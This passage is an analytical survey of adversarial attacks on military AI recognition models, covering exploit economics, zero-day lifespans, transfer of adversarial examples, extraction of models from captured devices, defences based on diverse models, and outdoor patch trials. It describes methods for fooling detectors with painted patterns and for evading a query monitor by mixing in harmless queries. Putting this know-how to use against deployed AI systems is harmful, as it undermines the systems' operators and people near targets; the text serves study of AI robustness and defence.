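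Axelrod and Iliev apply the formula to four historical cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four separate unknown flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy enough to go unnoticed for 17 months. Under the formula, such a weapon should be used early, and the attackers apparently did so. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010 had high persistence, because other countries had been content to rely on cheap Chinese supplies. It had low stealth, because the halt was impossible to miss and those countries began investing in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China wasted this leverage on a dispute over a detained fishing captain. These cases illustrate the formula more than they test it, since the two researchers judged persistence and stealth after the fact.

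### One mass use

In the die example, the stakes depend on events. A deceiver can also raise the stakes by using the exploit on many objects at once, and then the prospect of repair no longer deters the deceiver.

Suppose the deceiver paints 1,000 trucks for a one-day offensive. Under the earlier figures, the deceiver gains $49 million, or $47 million after the cost of the search. If each truck has even a 1 percent chance of revealing the exploit, the operator is almost certain to notice. But a repair that night would come too late to reduce the gain, so an exploit with no stealth at all would earn the same amount.

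To prevent this, the operator would have to repair the model during the battle. The deceiver has spent $3 million on search and paint, and saves trucks worth $50 million over the day. If the drones hunt at a steady rate for 24 hours, the deceiver recovers its costs in about an hour and a half. In that time the operator would have to notice the deception, retrain the model, check that the new version works and send it to drones that may already be in the air. Alternatively, the operator could make exploits so hard to find that F exceeds $49 million, 24.5 times the figure in the example.

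Fast repair therefore changes how a deceiver uses an exploit more than whether the exploit is worth having. Using it steadily on a few trucks a week is no longer worthwhile, so the sensible plan is to save it for a single large-scale use. The operator still benefits, because its drones work properly on all the other days, but they will fail when it needs them most.

The operator can also act against an exploit before it is used. It can watch for preparations. Painting 1,000 trucks takes workshops many days, and a drone or an informant may see the new pattern before the offensive starts. Tarpaulins would help the deceiver, and so would an exploit that relies on movement instead of paint. The operator can also change the model on a schedule, whether or not anyone has found a flaw, much as satellite broadcasters change their keys. This lowers persistence. With the steep payoffs of 1 to 32, an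 exploit that works only once is worth 21.3 if its persistence is 1, and its owner should wait for the 32. If routine changes cut persistence to 0.5, it is worth 12.0, and the owner should accept an 8. The operator then faces the exploit on a less important day, provided that the new version of the model lacks the old flaw.

### Britain and Window

Britain faced a choice of this kind in the Second World War. In early 1942 the researcher Joan Curran worked out how to blind radar by dropping strips of aluminium from aircraft. The strips, code-named Window, were cheap. They were half as long as the radar's wavelength and produced a cloud of false echoes. British intelligence soon learned that all German radars operated in at most three frequency ranges, so a few designs would work against nearly all of them.

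Britain nonetheless kept Window in reserve for more than a year. Frederick Lindemann, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that the Luftwaffe would quickly copy it and could launch a new Blitz. The commands responsible for air defence blocked its use until July 1943, when they expected their new radars to cope with retaliation. Germany had invented the same device and was holding it back for the same reason. When British bombers dropped Window over Hamburg, German searchlights and night fighters could not find them. Britain lost only 12 of 791 aircraft on the first night, and the week of raids killed more than 40,000 people. German bombers used their own strips that October, and German controllers learned to send fighters to wherever the foil was thickest, since that showed where the bombers were.

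Axelrod and Iliev's formula leaves out the risk Lindemann feared, that exposing an exploit may give it to the enemy as well as end its usefulness. If two armies train their recognition models on similar images, a pattern that hides one side's trucks may also hide the other's. An army that depends heavily on AI-guided drones would then have reason to repair its own model before using the pattern.

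### How long exploits last in ordinary software

Nobody has published persistence or stealth figures for military recognition models, but researchers have measured both in ordinary software. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, which implies a persistence close to 1. For stealth, they cite a finding that attacks using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, lasted 312 days on average.

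The best-known study of persistence is Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2017. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-days from a group that finds such flaws and builds exploits for them. Federal Times (2017) reported that the records ran from 2002 to 2016 and that 40 percent of the flaws were still unknown to the public. The flaws' average life expectancy was 6.9 years. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017), a quarter of them lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

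After a year, outsiders had found only about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile, a persistence of roughly 0.94. That is high enough for an owner to wait for a major crisis. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample was small and perhaps unusual, and that it recorded when flaws became public, so it would miss any that a rival intelligence agency found and kept secret. One exploit seller, however, told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life was closer to one year, ranging from one month to three years.

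In a later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues used a simulation with rough costs to estimate what short lifetimes would cost the Marines. Keeping at least five cyber weapons working at all times would take $125 million to $375 million over five years, or about $5 million to $15 million a year for each of the five. To estimate lifetimes, they counted the days from the last major update before a flaw's discovery to its patch for 233 flaws, most of which attackers had already used. The mean ranged from 73 days for web development software to 1,115 days for business network equipment.

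Those data end in 2022, before AI systems could find serious flaws on their own. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would reduce persistence, lead owners to use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes, and lower prices. Persistence now seems to be falling, as they predicted. Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on reports to the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that the list received five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (reposted in Willison, 2026). He added that two people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. The Linux kernel's documentation now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because other researchers tend to find it too, "often on the same day". Bagnall (2026) wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in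 Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

The figures of a third and 5.7 percent measure different things. Bagnall counted flaws that someone had already reported, which are probably easier to find. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three AI models on six harder flaws that they linked to Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's restricted model. Even when given the files that contained the flaws, the models found the right flaw in only 6 of 54 attempts, and all six successes involved the same two flaws. So rediscovery is uneven, and a country with a better AI than its rivals may still find flaws that they miss. But the advantage probably won't last for years. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, found that models anyone can download match the scores of closed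 models on security tests about eight months later.

In the same survey, which has the broadest data on what has changed, public records of new flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Where researchers knew the age of the faulty code, severe flaws at least ten years old, the long-lived kind that made RAND's average so high, turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

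An exploit can keep working after the flaw is found, until someone fixes it, and repair has not sped up overall. In a sample of 1,417 reports, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 percent of them. Companies that searched their own code did much better. A military operator could likewise use AI to find thousands of patterns that fool its own model and still lack the engineers to repair it.

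There is little sign so far that owners are using their exploits sooner. If they were, attackers should be exploiting more flaws before the flaws are made public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that, among flaws known to have been exploited, the share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9 percent in 2025 to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to known attack also fell, from 120 days to 80. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which uses a different collection of flaws, reports a median of zero days for 2025, but most of the decline to that level came between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could have caused it. The two results differ too much to establish how quickly attackers move, and neither dataset can include the exploits that governments are still keeping secret.

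### Why recognition models may differ

Even within software, mean lifetimes differed fifteenfold between types of product, so there is little reason to expect any one figure to hold for a drone's recognition model. Some differences between software and military models favour the deceiver. Public records from the first ten months of 2026 list more than 10,000 people and groups as finders of software flaws, but hardly anyone outside the two armies will test a missile's model, so an exploit against it may stay secret for longer. Its use may also be harder to detect than an intrusion, which can leave traces in a company's records. A pattern that hides trucks is more likely to go unnoticed if people or other sensors rarely look at the same ground.

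Repairing a recognition model also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer can fix one of the flaws in David and Gervais's test by adding a missing check on the length of a message, but a recognition model has no single faulty line to correct. Engineers can retrain it on pictures of a captured pattern, but the new version may still miss a slightly different pattern, or the same one from another angle. However, retraining could also defeat patterns that the engineers have never seen, and an operator has full access to its own model, so it can search for weaknesses without waiting for outsiders to report them.

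Physical exploits can also fail without anyone fixing the flaw they use. Mud covers the paint, the leaves fall, or the operator fits a new camera for reasons unrelated to deception. A software exploit doesn't wear out in this way, so a physical pattern could have lower persistence than a software flaw even if nobody discovers the pattern.

A deceiver may not know when its exploit has stopped working. Axelrod and Iliev assume that an exploit's owner can estimate its persistence and stealth. An intruder whose software exploit stops working usually finds out when the intrusion fails, and loses little. A deceiver with painted trucks may find out only when drones start hitting them. If commanders trusted the paint enough to move trucks in the open, they could lose more of them than if they had never had the exploit. A drone operator who finds a flaw therefore has a good reason to repair it quietly,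 so that the deceiver keeps trusting the paint.

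## Laboratory tests of identical, similar and deliberately different models

In the break-even rule, p is the amount by which an exploit lowers a truck's chance of destruction. The size of p depends on how many of the drones overhead make the same mistake. Researchers have studied this in the laboratory, mostly with small image classifiers, by finding an exploit against one model and trying it on others.

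### Identical copies and universal patterns

Two identical copies of a model make the same mistake when they receive the same image file, and no experiment is needed to show this. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from this fact. In its hypothetical example, a malicious buyer of a self-driving car studies the car's model at leisure, alters a road sign to fool it and waits for another owner to drive past. If the second car runs the same model, the sign will fool it too.

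In the field, camera noise, compression and viewing angle all change the pixel values, which could stop an exploit that depends on precise values while a cruder one still works. A test that feeds the same file to every copy leaves out these changes, so it can't show whether an exploit would survive them.

The exploit must also work on pictures the deceiver has never seen, because the enemy's drone photographs the truck after it has been painted. Lohn's triceratops attack would fail this requirement, since the program computed its changes for one photograph. The patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed came closer, because each one caused errors on most of the images it was added to. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines such a universal attack as a single change that confuses a model for all or most inputs.

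The reuse argument depends on one pattern working across many trucks and views as much as it depends on identical copies of the model. If every truck and every view needed its own search, the deceiver would pay for discovery each time, and F would become part of c. The early universal patterns show that one search can be enough for many images. But those patterns covered the entire picture, including sky and road, while a deceiver controls little more than the surface of the truck.

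### Why an exploit for one model fools another

Exploits often transfer between models trained for the same task, even when the models differ in design. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) summarises the explanations. An attack program computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in each pixel that raises the model's error fastest. If two models have similar gradients, a change that misleads one will tend to mislead the other. Demontis and colleagues found that this similarity was critical to transfer, as was a smooth relationship between the pixels and the error. Smoothness probably matters because an exploit that relies on an irregularity in one model will fail on models that don't share it. Other researchers have linked transfer to the visual features that two models have in common.

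For these reasons, Ding and colleagues expect little from the easiest ways of making models differ. Engineers can change the random numbers with which training begins, or the order of the training images, but the resulting models tend to be much alike. They can also change the model's design, but this isn't guaranteed to work, and for a hard task there may be few good designs to choose from.

Measured rates of transfer vary widely. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) computed exploits against one classifier and tried them on a newly trained classifier of the same design. The exploits fooled the second model 6.7 percent of the time on handwritten digits, 7.2 percent on German road signs and 17.3 percent on small pictures of animals and vehicles. Yet Ding and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 79 percent among five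 models trained specifically to resist transfer.

Part of the gap probably comes from how much the exploits changed the image. Song and colleagues mostly used exploits that changed it just enough to cross the first model's boundary between two labels. The second model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so most of the exploits failed against it. When the researchers allowed larger changes, a larger share worked on the second model.

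Laboratory attackers keep their changes small so that people won't notice them. Someone painting a truck needs to disguise the pattern only if a person reviews the drone's pictures, and then it only has to look like camouflage. The low rates may therefore understate how often a bold pattern could fool a fleet of separately trained models.

### What one captured drone gives away

If all drones of a type run the same model, an attacker who extracts the parameters from one has white-box knowledge of the rest. Many civilian phone apps similarly store a recognition model on the phone, where the user can take it apart.

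*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that stored models on the phone. In 602 of these (41 percent), the models were not encrypted, so anyone could copy the files. The other apps had to decrypt their models to run them. The researchers installed such apps on their own phones and used a common tool to watch the apps' memory and copy each model just before the app released the memory that held it. This deliberately simple method worked on nearly two-thirds of the encrypted apps they tried, including some whose developers had encrypted the models several times.

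They recovered 18 different models in this way. Because developers buy models from the same few suppliers, those 18 were used in 347 apps, or 43 percent of all the apps with protected models. The most widely shared model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Extraction has since become easier to automate. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models compiled into program code, cites a tool that extracts models from phone apps and got 82.73 percent of them to run.

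A drone maker can protect a model better than most app developers do. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping the parameters in a secure area of the processor or building them into a chip. But Sun and colleagues found that 54 percent of the apps used the phone's graphics processor for speed, and secure areas can't easily use one. A drone that has to analyse video in flight may face the same conflict between speed and security. The researchers had working phones, however. Armies routinely take captured drones apart, but the memory of one that has crashed or burned may be unreadable.

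If a captured drone still works, the deceiver can test even a well-protected model by showing it pictures and recording its outputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding an exploit this way might take 10,000 queries, and they consider about a million feasible for the owner of a device. Capture therefore lowers F whether or not the deceiver can extract the model's parameters.

### How many exploits a fleet can withstand

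*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a measure of how many exploits a deceiver would need against a fleet that contains several models. A transfer rate doesn't show this because it only describes what happens between two models.

Take a group of M models and one image. The attacker may change the image only within a fixed limit and wants to fool at least a share s of the group. Let k be the smallest number of different changed images that together achieve this, where a model counts as fooled if any one of the k images fools it. The systemic adversarial robustness of the group is then

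k / M

and by definition it is 1 if no collection of images reaches the target. Suppose an attacker wants to fool all of a group of 20 models. If one image fools them all, the value is 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs an image of its own, the value is 1. For ten thousand copies of one frozen model that can be fooled at all, it is 1/10,000, the lowest that a group of that size can have.

The usual tests would miss this difference. An attacker who attacks the models one at a time can fool all 20 in either group, so both groups get the same score for individual robustness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the first kind of group a vulnerability monoculture, after the software monoculture that Geer and colleagues warned about.

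Finding k is a version of the set cover problem. Each changed image corresponds to the set of models it fools, and the task is to cover enough of the group with as few sets as possible. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The sets are also not known in advance, so the only way to learn which models an image fools is to make the image and test it.

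The researchers therefore estimate k with a greedy method. They search for a single image that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they reach the target share. If a joint search fools none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone. The estimate, k̂, is the number of images used.

A greedy choice early on can lead to a wasteful total, but only up to a point. If the target is τ models, and each search finds an image that fools at least a fraction α of the number that the best possible image would fool, then

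k ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k

For 17 models out of 20 and a perfect search, the estimate is at most 3.8 times the true value. If the searches are only half as good as the best possible, it may be 6.7 times the true value. The formula shows that a group can be easier to break than estimated, but not harder. It can't be used to certify any particular result, because nobody can observe α in practice.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the method on three groups of 20 classifiers that read handwritten digits. In the low-diversity group, all the models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. In the medium group, the researchers also varied the sampling and distortion of the training images and other details of training. In the high-diversity group, they varied the design as well, mixing simple networks with several kinds of convolutional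 network, a type commonly used for images. When the researchers tightly limited how much an attacker could change the image, the attacker needed substantially more exploits against the high-diversity group than against either of the others. The high-diversity group kept this advantage when they loosened the limit.

This supports Ding and colleagues' doubts about relying on new random numbers alone. But the high-diversity group was also the most accurate, at 99.2 percent against 98.0 and 98.3 for the other two. A model that no permitted change can fool raises the measure just as one with unusual weaknesses does, so part of the group's advantage may have come from better models rather than more varied ones.

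The next experiment avoids most of this problem because it follows one group over time. The researchers trained a separate "teacher" model, had it label 240,000 images of digits, and trained the 20 high-diversity models further on those labels. The number of exploits needed to fool 85 percent of the group fell substantially, while the models' individual robustness barely changed. The same happened with language models. After further training on the outputs of two teacher models in succession, the mean number of inputs needed to break every model fell from 3.26 to 1.73 in a group of six and from 5.41 to 3.82 in a group of eight.

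An operator can't judge the diversity of a fleet by counting suppliers. Two firms with different engineers and network designs might still produce drones that miss the same truck if both used the same large model to label their training images. Testing each product separately would not reveal that they share this weakness.

For concealment, though, the measure understates the strength of a mixed fleet, because it allows the attacker k different images, while a truck can carry only one pattern at a time. If one pattern fools half of a large fleet and another fools the other half, k is only 2, but a truck with either pattern is still visible to half of the drones.

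### A different model in every drone

The obvious remedy is to make each copy different. Training every copy separately takes time, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to alter a model after training. Their most effective method adds a small second component to each copy. Each copy has its own secret number, which generates hidden patterns for each label. The component scores each label according to how closely the image matches that label's patterns, and the copy adds these scores to the original model's.

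On ordinary images, the sum nearly always gives the same answer as the original model. But small changes to the pixels alter the component's scores much more steeply than the original model's. An attack program searches for the quickest way to produce a wrong label, so it adjusts the image to that copy's hidden patterns. The adjustment has little effect on another copy, because its hidden patterns are different.

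The researchers tested this on two sets of images, using three attack methods that need only the label a model returns. For each way of making copies, they made ten and counted how often an exploit found on one copy also fooled another. The ranges below cover the three attacks.

| How the copies differ | Animals and vehicles | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% |
| Separate training | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
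| Secret component | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Both | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

Most of the attacks still fooled the copy they targeted more than 94 percent of the time, so the remedy leaves F nearly unchanged. It works by making the attacks fail when they are reused against other copies.

The economic effect could be large. The invented deceiver spends $2 million on an exploit and $1,000 per truck on paint to protect trucks worth $100,000 each. If one drone looks at each truck and would certainly have found it without the paint, an exploit that always works against identical copies pays for itself at the 21st truck. Against separately trained copies, the most successful of the three attacks on road signs would have a p of 0.078 and would break even at the 295th truck. Against copies with both kinds of difference, p would be 0.023 and the exploit would break even at the 1,539th. If p fell below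 0.01, the paint would cost more than it saved. It is difficult to lower p that far by other means, but using different copies comes close in this test.

The real benefit is smaller than in the test, partly because the test attacks sought small changes to the image. Small changes transfer less well between models than large ones, so a deceiver using bold paint might do better.

The second concerns Zhang and colleagues' assumption, in the main test, that a buyer can query a copy but can't read its parameters. An army that extracted the parameters from a captured drone might be able to remove the secret component and study the original model, which every other drone shares. Separately trained models don't have this weakness because they have no common original.

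The third is that an army that uses drones in large numbers will lose more than one. Zhang and colleagues simulated a group of buyers who pool their copies, and assumed for this test that the buyers had extracted the parameters. The buyers averaged the outputs of all their copies, attacked the average, and kept only the exploits that fooled every copy in the pool. Averaging partly cancels the hidden patterns and leaves what the copies have in common. As the pool grew, the exploits fooled copies outside it more often. Protection declined gradually, roughly in proportion to the number of copies in the pool, and at every size tested the altered copies still did better than separately trained ones without the component.

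The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation. It adds a share of another label's score to each label's score and shuffles the pairs differently in each copy. Used alone, it let 7.9 to 34.0 percent of exploits through, which was worse than separate training in most of the tests. It also limits the number of different copies, because a model with n labels allows at most n! shuffles. Ten labels allow 3.6 million, but four labels, such as tanks, trucks, radars and civilian vehicles, allow only 24.

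Zhang and colleagues suggest that making copies different could also help identify which copy an exploit was computed against. The exploit carries traces of that copy's hidden patterns, so an operator that keeps a record of the secret numbers might be able to work out from a captured exploit which lost drone the deceiver had studied.

### Models that vote and models that change

An operator can also put a group of models, called an ensemble, into each drone. Some training methods penalise the models in an ensemble for sharing weaknesses. These methods train all the models together and compare them in pairs, so the computation required rises with the square of the number of models. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with two models and with six, far fewer than would be needed to give each of ten thousand drones a different model. One of these methods produced the group of five with a transfer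 rate of 79 percent.

Song and colleagues instead had each device make its own ensemble after delivery. The device adds random numbers to the parameters of the standard factory model it arrives with, retrains the result on stored images until its accuracy recovers, and repeats the process to get more versions. A 280-gram computer board of the kind used in vehicles produced 20 road-sign models in about 45 minutes. The random numbers never leave the device, so someone who has stolen the factory model knows only roughly what the device is running.

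The 20 models then vote on each image. Exploits that the researchers computed against the factory model always fooled it. With the best settings, the vote gave the right answer for 98 percent of these exploits, both on road signs and on pictures of animals and vehicles. The versions also tended to give different wrong answers, so disagreement served as an alarm.

This is strong protection against a thief who has only the factory model. But Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker also knows the procedure and has the training images. Such an attacker could make 20 versions of its own and search for a pattern that fools all of them. The researchers didn't test that attack, which would probably succeed more often. Their results suggest that deriving every version from the same model weakens the defence, because versions trained from scratch resisted the exploits better than versions derived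 from the factory model. On handwritten digits, training from scratch raised the defence's success rate to nearly 100 percent.

Rotation varies the model over time instead of across devices. *EI-MTD* (2020), which proposes switching models among small devices, notes that switching achieves nothing if the models are identical. It also says that small models are generally more vulnerable than large ones, which is a problem for drones with little computing power.

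*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents a rotation scheme for owners whose models are stolen repeatedly. After each theft, the owner replaces the stolen version with a new one, trained on the original images plus a fresh set of artificial ones. The new version comes with filters that cover all the stolen versions. An exploit computed against a stolen version fits that version more closely than ordinary images do, so the filters reject it.

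The system withstood 7 to 10 thefts before exploits began to get through fairly often. The researchers also adapted ensemble methods to the same purpose, but these could not reliably withstand even one theft. Attackers who designed exploits to evade the filters typically reduced the number of thefts the system could withstand by less than one. Ding and colleagues later chose the artificial images by calculation instead of at random and reported significantly better resistance, with and without a filter.

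Withstanding seven to ten thefts might be enough for a hospital's computer but not for an army. If the enemy captured a readable copy of each new version within a month, the operator would run out of versions in less than a year and then need new training data or a new idea. The scheme also depends on noticing the theft. A company may find traces of a break-in in its records, but a drone operator knows only that a drone failed to return. The safe course would be to treat every loss over enemy territory as a theft, which could mean changing the model constantly.

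Such a filter could have an unexpected advantage in war, though. If it works on painted vehicles, a truck wearing an outdated pattern would be more conspicuous than an unpainted truck, because the drone would flag the pattern as an attack. The deceiver would then have to repaint every truck after each rotation, just as after a repair.

### What difference costs

Deliberately different models lose little accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the secret component lowered average accuracy from 96.3 to 94.5 percent on animals and vehicles and from 95.8 to 95.3 percent on road signs. The first drop means about 50 percent more errors, which would matter to people near the target. Song and colleagues' voting models were as accurate as the factory model or slightly better.

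Hardening a single model is less efficient by this standard. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier normally and another on adversarial examples, using the same set of animal and vehicle images. The hardened model correctly classified 82.6 percent of ordinary images, against 93.1 percent for the normal one. Under a white-box attack, it correctly classified 51.6 percent, against 2.3 percent. But an attacker who kept trying still fooled the hardened model in all 100 trials, after an average of 21 queries instead of 7, and a computer can make 14 extra queries with almost no effort.

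When Song and colleagues had the 20 models vote and treated any disagreement as an alarm, more than 20 percent of ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles set it off. On road signs, with settings that stopped nearly every exploit, the system requested human help for one ordinary image in 25, and the researchers assumed that the person never made a mistake. A drone searching a landscape would send its operators frequent false alarms, and a drone that had lost its radio link could not ask them for help. Running 20 models also takes more computing than running one, so the researchers ran them one after another and stopped once enough of them agreed, which took between 3 and 8 models on average, depending on the settings.

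Testing may be the greatest obstacle to using deliberately different models. A maker who has tested one model thoroughly can expect ten thousand copies to behave in the same way. If the models differ, they may have the same average accuracy and still make different mistakes, and one of them might confuse ambulances with missile launchers. Under Song and colleagues' scheme, the models don't exist until after delivery, so the device has to approve them itself by checking their accuracy on stored images. Commanders who hesitate to install an untested update would have more reason to hesitate over models approved this way.

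Using different models also costs the operator part of its main advantage, that a repair can be copied as easily as an exploit. The size of this loss depends on how the copies differ. Zhang and colleagues needed about 3,800 seconds on one graphics processor to train each separate copy. At that rate, repairing a fleet of ten thousand would take about 440 days on one processor, or less than five days on a hundred. A military model would probably take far longer to train than their small classifier. The secret component avoids retraining each copy, since the operator can repair the original model once and then attach a new component to each copy. In the tests, a component took up two kilobytes and added 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 that the model needed for each image. Devices that make their own versions would have to retrain after every update from the factory.

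An operator therefore has to choose between two kinds of protection. Training models separately protects better when an enemy extracts a model's parameters, but it makes each repair slow. Adding a secret component keeps repairs easy, but the protection depends on keeping the shared original hidden. As a compromise, the operator could train a few originals separately and give each drone a secretly altered copy of one of them. In the tests, combining the two methods matched or beat either one alone against all three attacks.

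### From image files to painted trucks

All of these image experiments used edited files, most of them tiny. The images of digits measured 28 by 28 pixels, and those of road signs, animals and vehicles measured 32 by 32. In Song and colleagues' tests, the object already filled the frame, and they assumed that an earlier stage had found it and cropped it correctly. A military drone first has to find a truck in a wide landscape, and an exploit may work against that step instead.

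An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel to an exact value. A painter can't control the background, the light or the enemy's camera, and a printer may not reproduce the computed colours. This difference makes success rates on files overestimate how well painted patterns would work. But experimenters also limit how far each pixel may change, usually to an amount that people barely notice. Painters can ignore that limit, which makes the same rates an underestimate. The experiments don't show which error is larger.

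Eykholt and colleagues object most strongly to the access that researchers grant their attackers. Published attacks commonly assume that the attacker can read the model or query it without limit, and skip the work of gaining that access. They also assume that the model's owner does nothing in the meantime. When Eykholt and colleagues added a simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50, it caught 93 of 100 white-box attacks on the hardened model, usually at the second round of queries. Attackers could evade the monitor by mixing in enough harmless queries, but this took more time and required a good guess at how many past queries it stored.

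This criticism applies fully to an online service, and to any army that has never held the enemy's drone. It applies much less after a capture, because the deceiver can query the captured drone freely without its owner seeing the queries, which is nearly the access that the laboratory tests assume. The deceiver still has to reproduce the resulting pattern in paint and use it to hide a whole truck from a moving drone.

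## Outdoor trials of hiding real objects from AI

The main case against the argument from reuse came from the RAND Corporation, which also published the study of zero-days. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether a deceiver could hide a valuable object from American surveillance. They concluded that exploits of this kind pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, partly because cheaper and more practical tricks often exist. (This is not the Zhang who proposed giving each buyer a different copy. Lohn, who made the triceratops image, is a co-author.)

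The team imagined an operator who searches with cameras, radar and radio interception. People can study only a small share of the data, so AI goes through it and people check only what it flags. The team left decoys for later work. They also excluded attacks that alter images inside the operator's network, because a deceiver with that access could do more destructive things. The tests are now at least four years old, and some of their conclusions hold up better than others.

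### What secrecy is worth

RAND's first experiment measured how much less effective an exploit becomes when the attacker knows less about the model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles, and it labelled 73 percent of them correctly. Their attack changed each pixel's value slightly in the direction that increased the classifier's error. When the attacker had the model's parameters, accuracy fell to 8 percent.

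An attacker without the target model's parameters had to work from a substitute model. With the original training images and the target's design, such an attacker cut the target's accuracy to 10 percent. Accuracy fell to 15 or 16 percent when the attacker had only one of the two, and to 18 percent with neither. Blurring the substitute's training images, to imitate an attacker with a different camera, raised accuracy to 20 percent.

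Secrecy therefore saved at most 12 points of accuracy, while the attack took away more than 50. The researchers suspect that the substitute was unusually close to the real model because their pictures were so uniform. A military deceiver would have to collect and label its own pictures, which could be expensive, but this is part of F, so the deceiver pays it only once.

The team also tested "shelved" models as a defence against theft. The operator divides its training images into parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the others in reserve. Three models, each trained on a third of the images, kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for the model trained on all of them, because they had less data to learn from. Replacing a stolen model with a shelved one would still help slightly, since the full model fell to 8 percent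 once the attacker had its parameters. Shan and colleagues' rotation scheme avoids the accuracy lost to smaller training sets because it doesn't divide the images.

Another defence scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent, because these networks recognise things by local patterns that scrambling destroys.

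### The Jeep trial

For the outdoor trial, RAND's Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They used three detection models, which must locate an object in a scene as well as name it. They computed printable patches with full knowledge of each model and designed them to work at different scales. On edited images, the patches cut detection almost to zero for all three models.

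The patches were much less effective outdoors. At a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they made the models see the Jeep as two objects instead of one. Above that height, the camera could no longer pick out the patterns clearly, and the effect stopped. Even the double detection was only a modest success, since an operator would still have something to investigate.

The researchers then considered a surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and viewing a target up to 250 kilometres away. They judged that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, so it could protect a fixed site but not a vehicle. They extrapolated this estimate from the Jeep trial, and it applies to distant aircraft. It does not apply to a cheap drone that hunts trucks from 50 metres up, which is the kind of machine armies are most likely to mass-produce.

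Height matters less than how much ground each pixel covers. A sharper camera at 400 feet would show more of the truck, but it would also make the pattern visible again. The operator gains most at distances where the truck is still recognisable but the pattern's finer details have blurred.

### Patterns that reached farther

In an earlier trial from higher up, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patterns on paper sheets about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, laid them on the roofs of three cars and filmed the cars from above. Woo and Lee (2026), who compare the same field results with new digital tests in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give the camera heights as about 40 and 60 metres. The patterns lowered the detector's confidence scores for the cars by 25 to 80 percent.

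Lower confidence does not always mean a miss, and the effect varied widely. In a car park, a white car in the sun kept 75 percent of its usual score, while a blue car in the shade kept 21 percent. On a side street, the white car in the sun kept only 29 percent. In the digital tests, random patterns also lowered scores by 22 to 51 percent, so part of the effect probably came from covering the roof with anything. The field trial had no random pattern for comparison.

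Du and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each place from pictures of that place. A deceiver who has to do this pays part of F again at every new location. Training one pattern to withstand simulated rain, fog and snow might have avoided that, but it made the pattern less effective. Woo and Lee also found that such training reduced effectiveness.

Patterned strips on the ground around the car worked best on edited images, but outdoors they worked less well than roof patches. Woo and Lee think small errors in placement or viewpoint disrupt the strips' alignment with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

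The best evidence in the deceiver's favour comes from a more recent paper, *CDUPatch* (2025). Long, Jiang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, fooled detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat camera by putting a single printed foam board, 1.2 metres square, on a car's roof. They flew two commercial drones over real cars and found that their patterns worked from every side and from about 10 to 90 or 100 metres away, as long as the board was not tilted more than 50 to 60 degrees from the camera.

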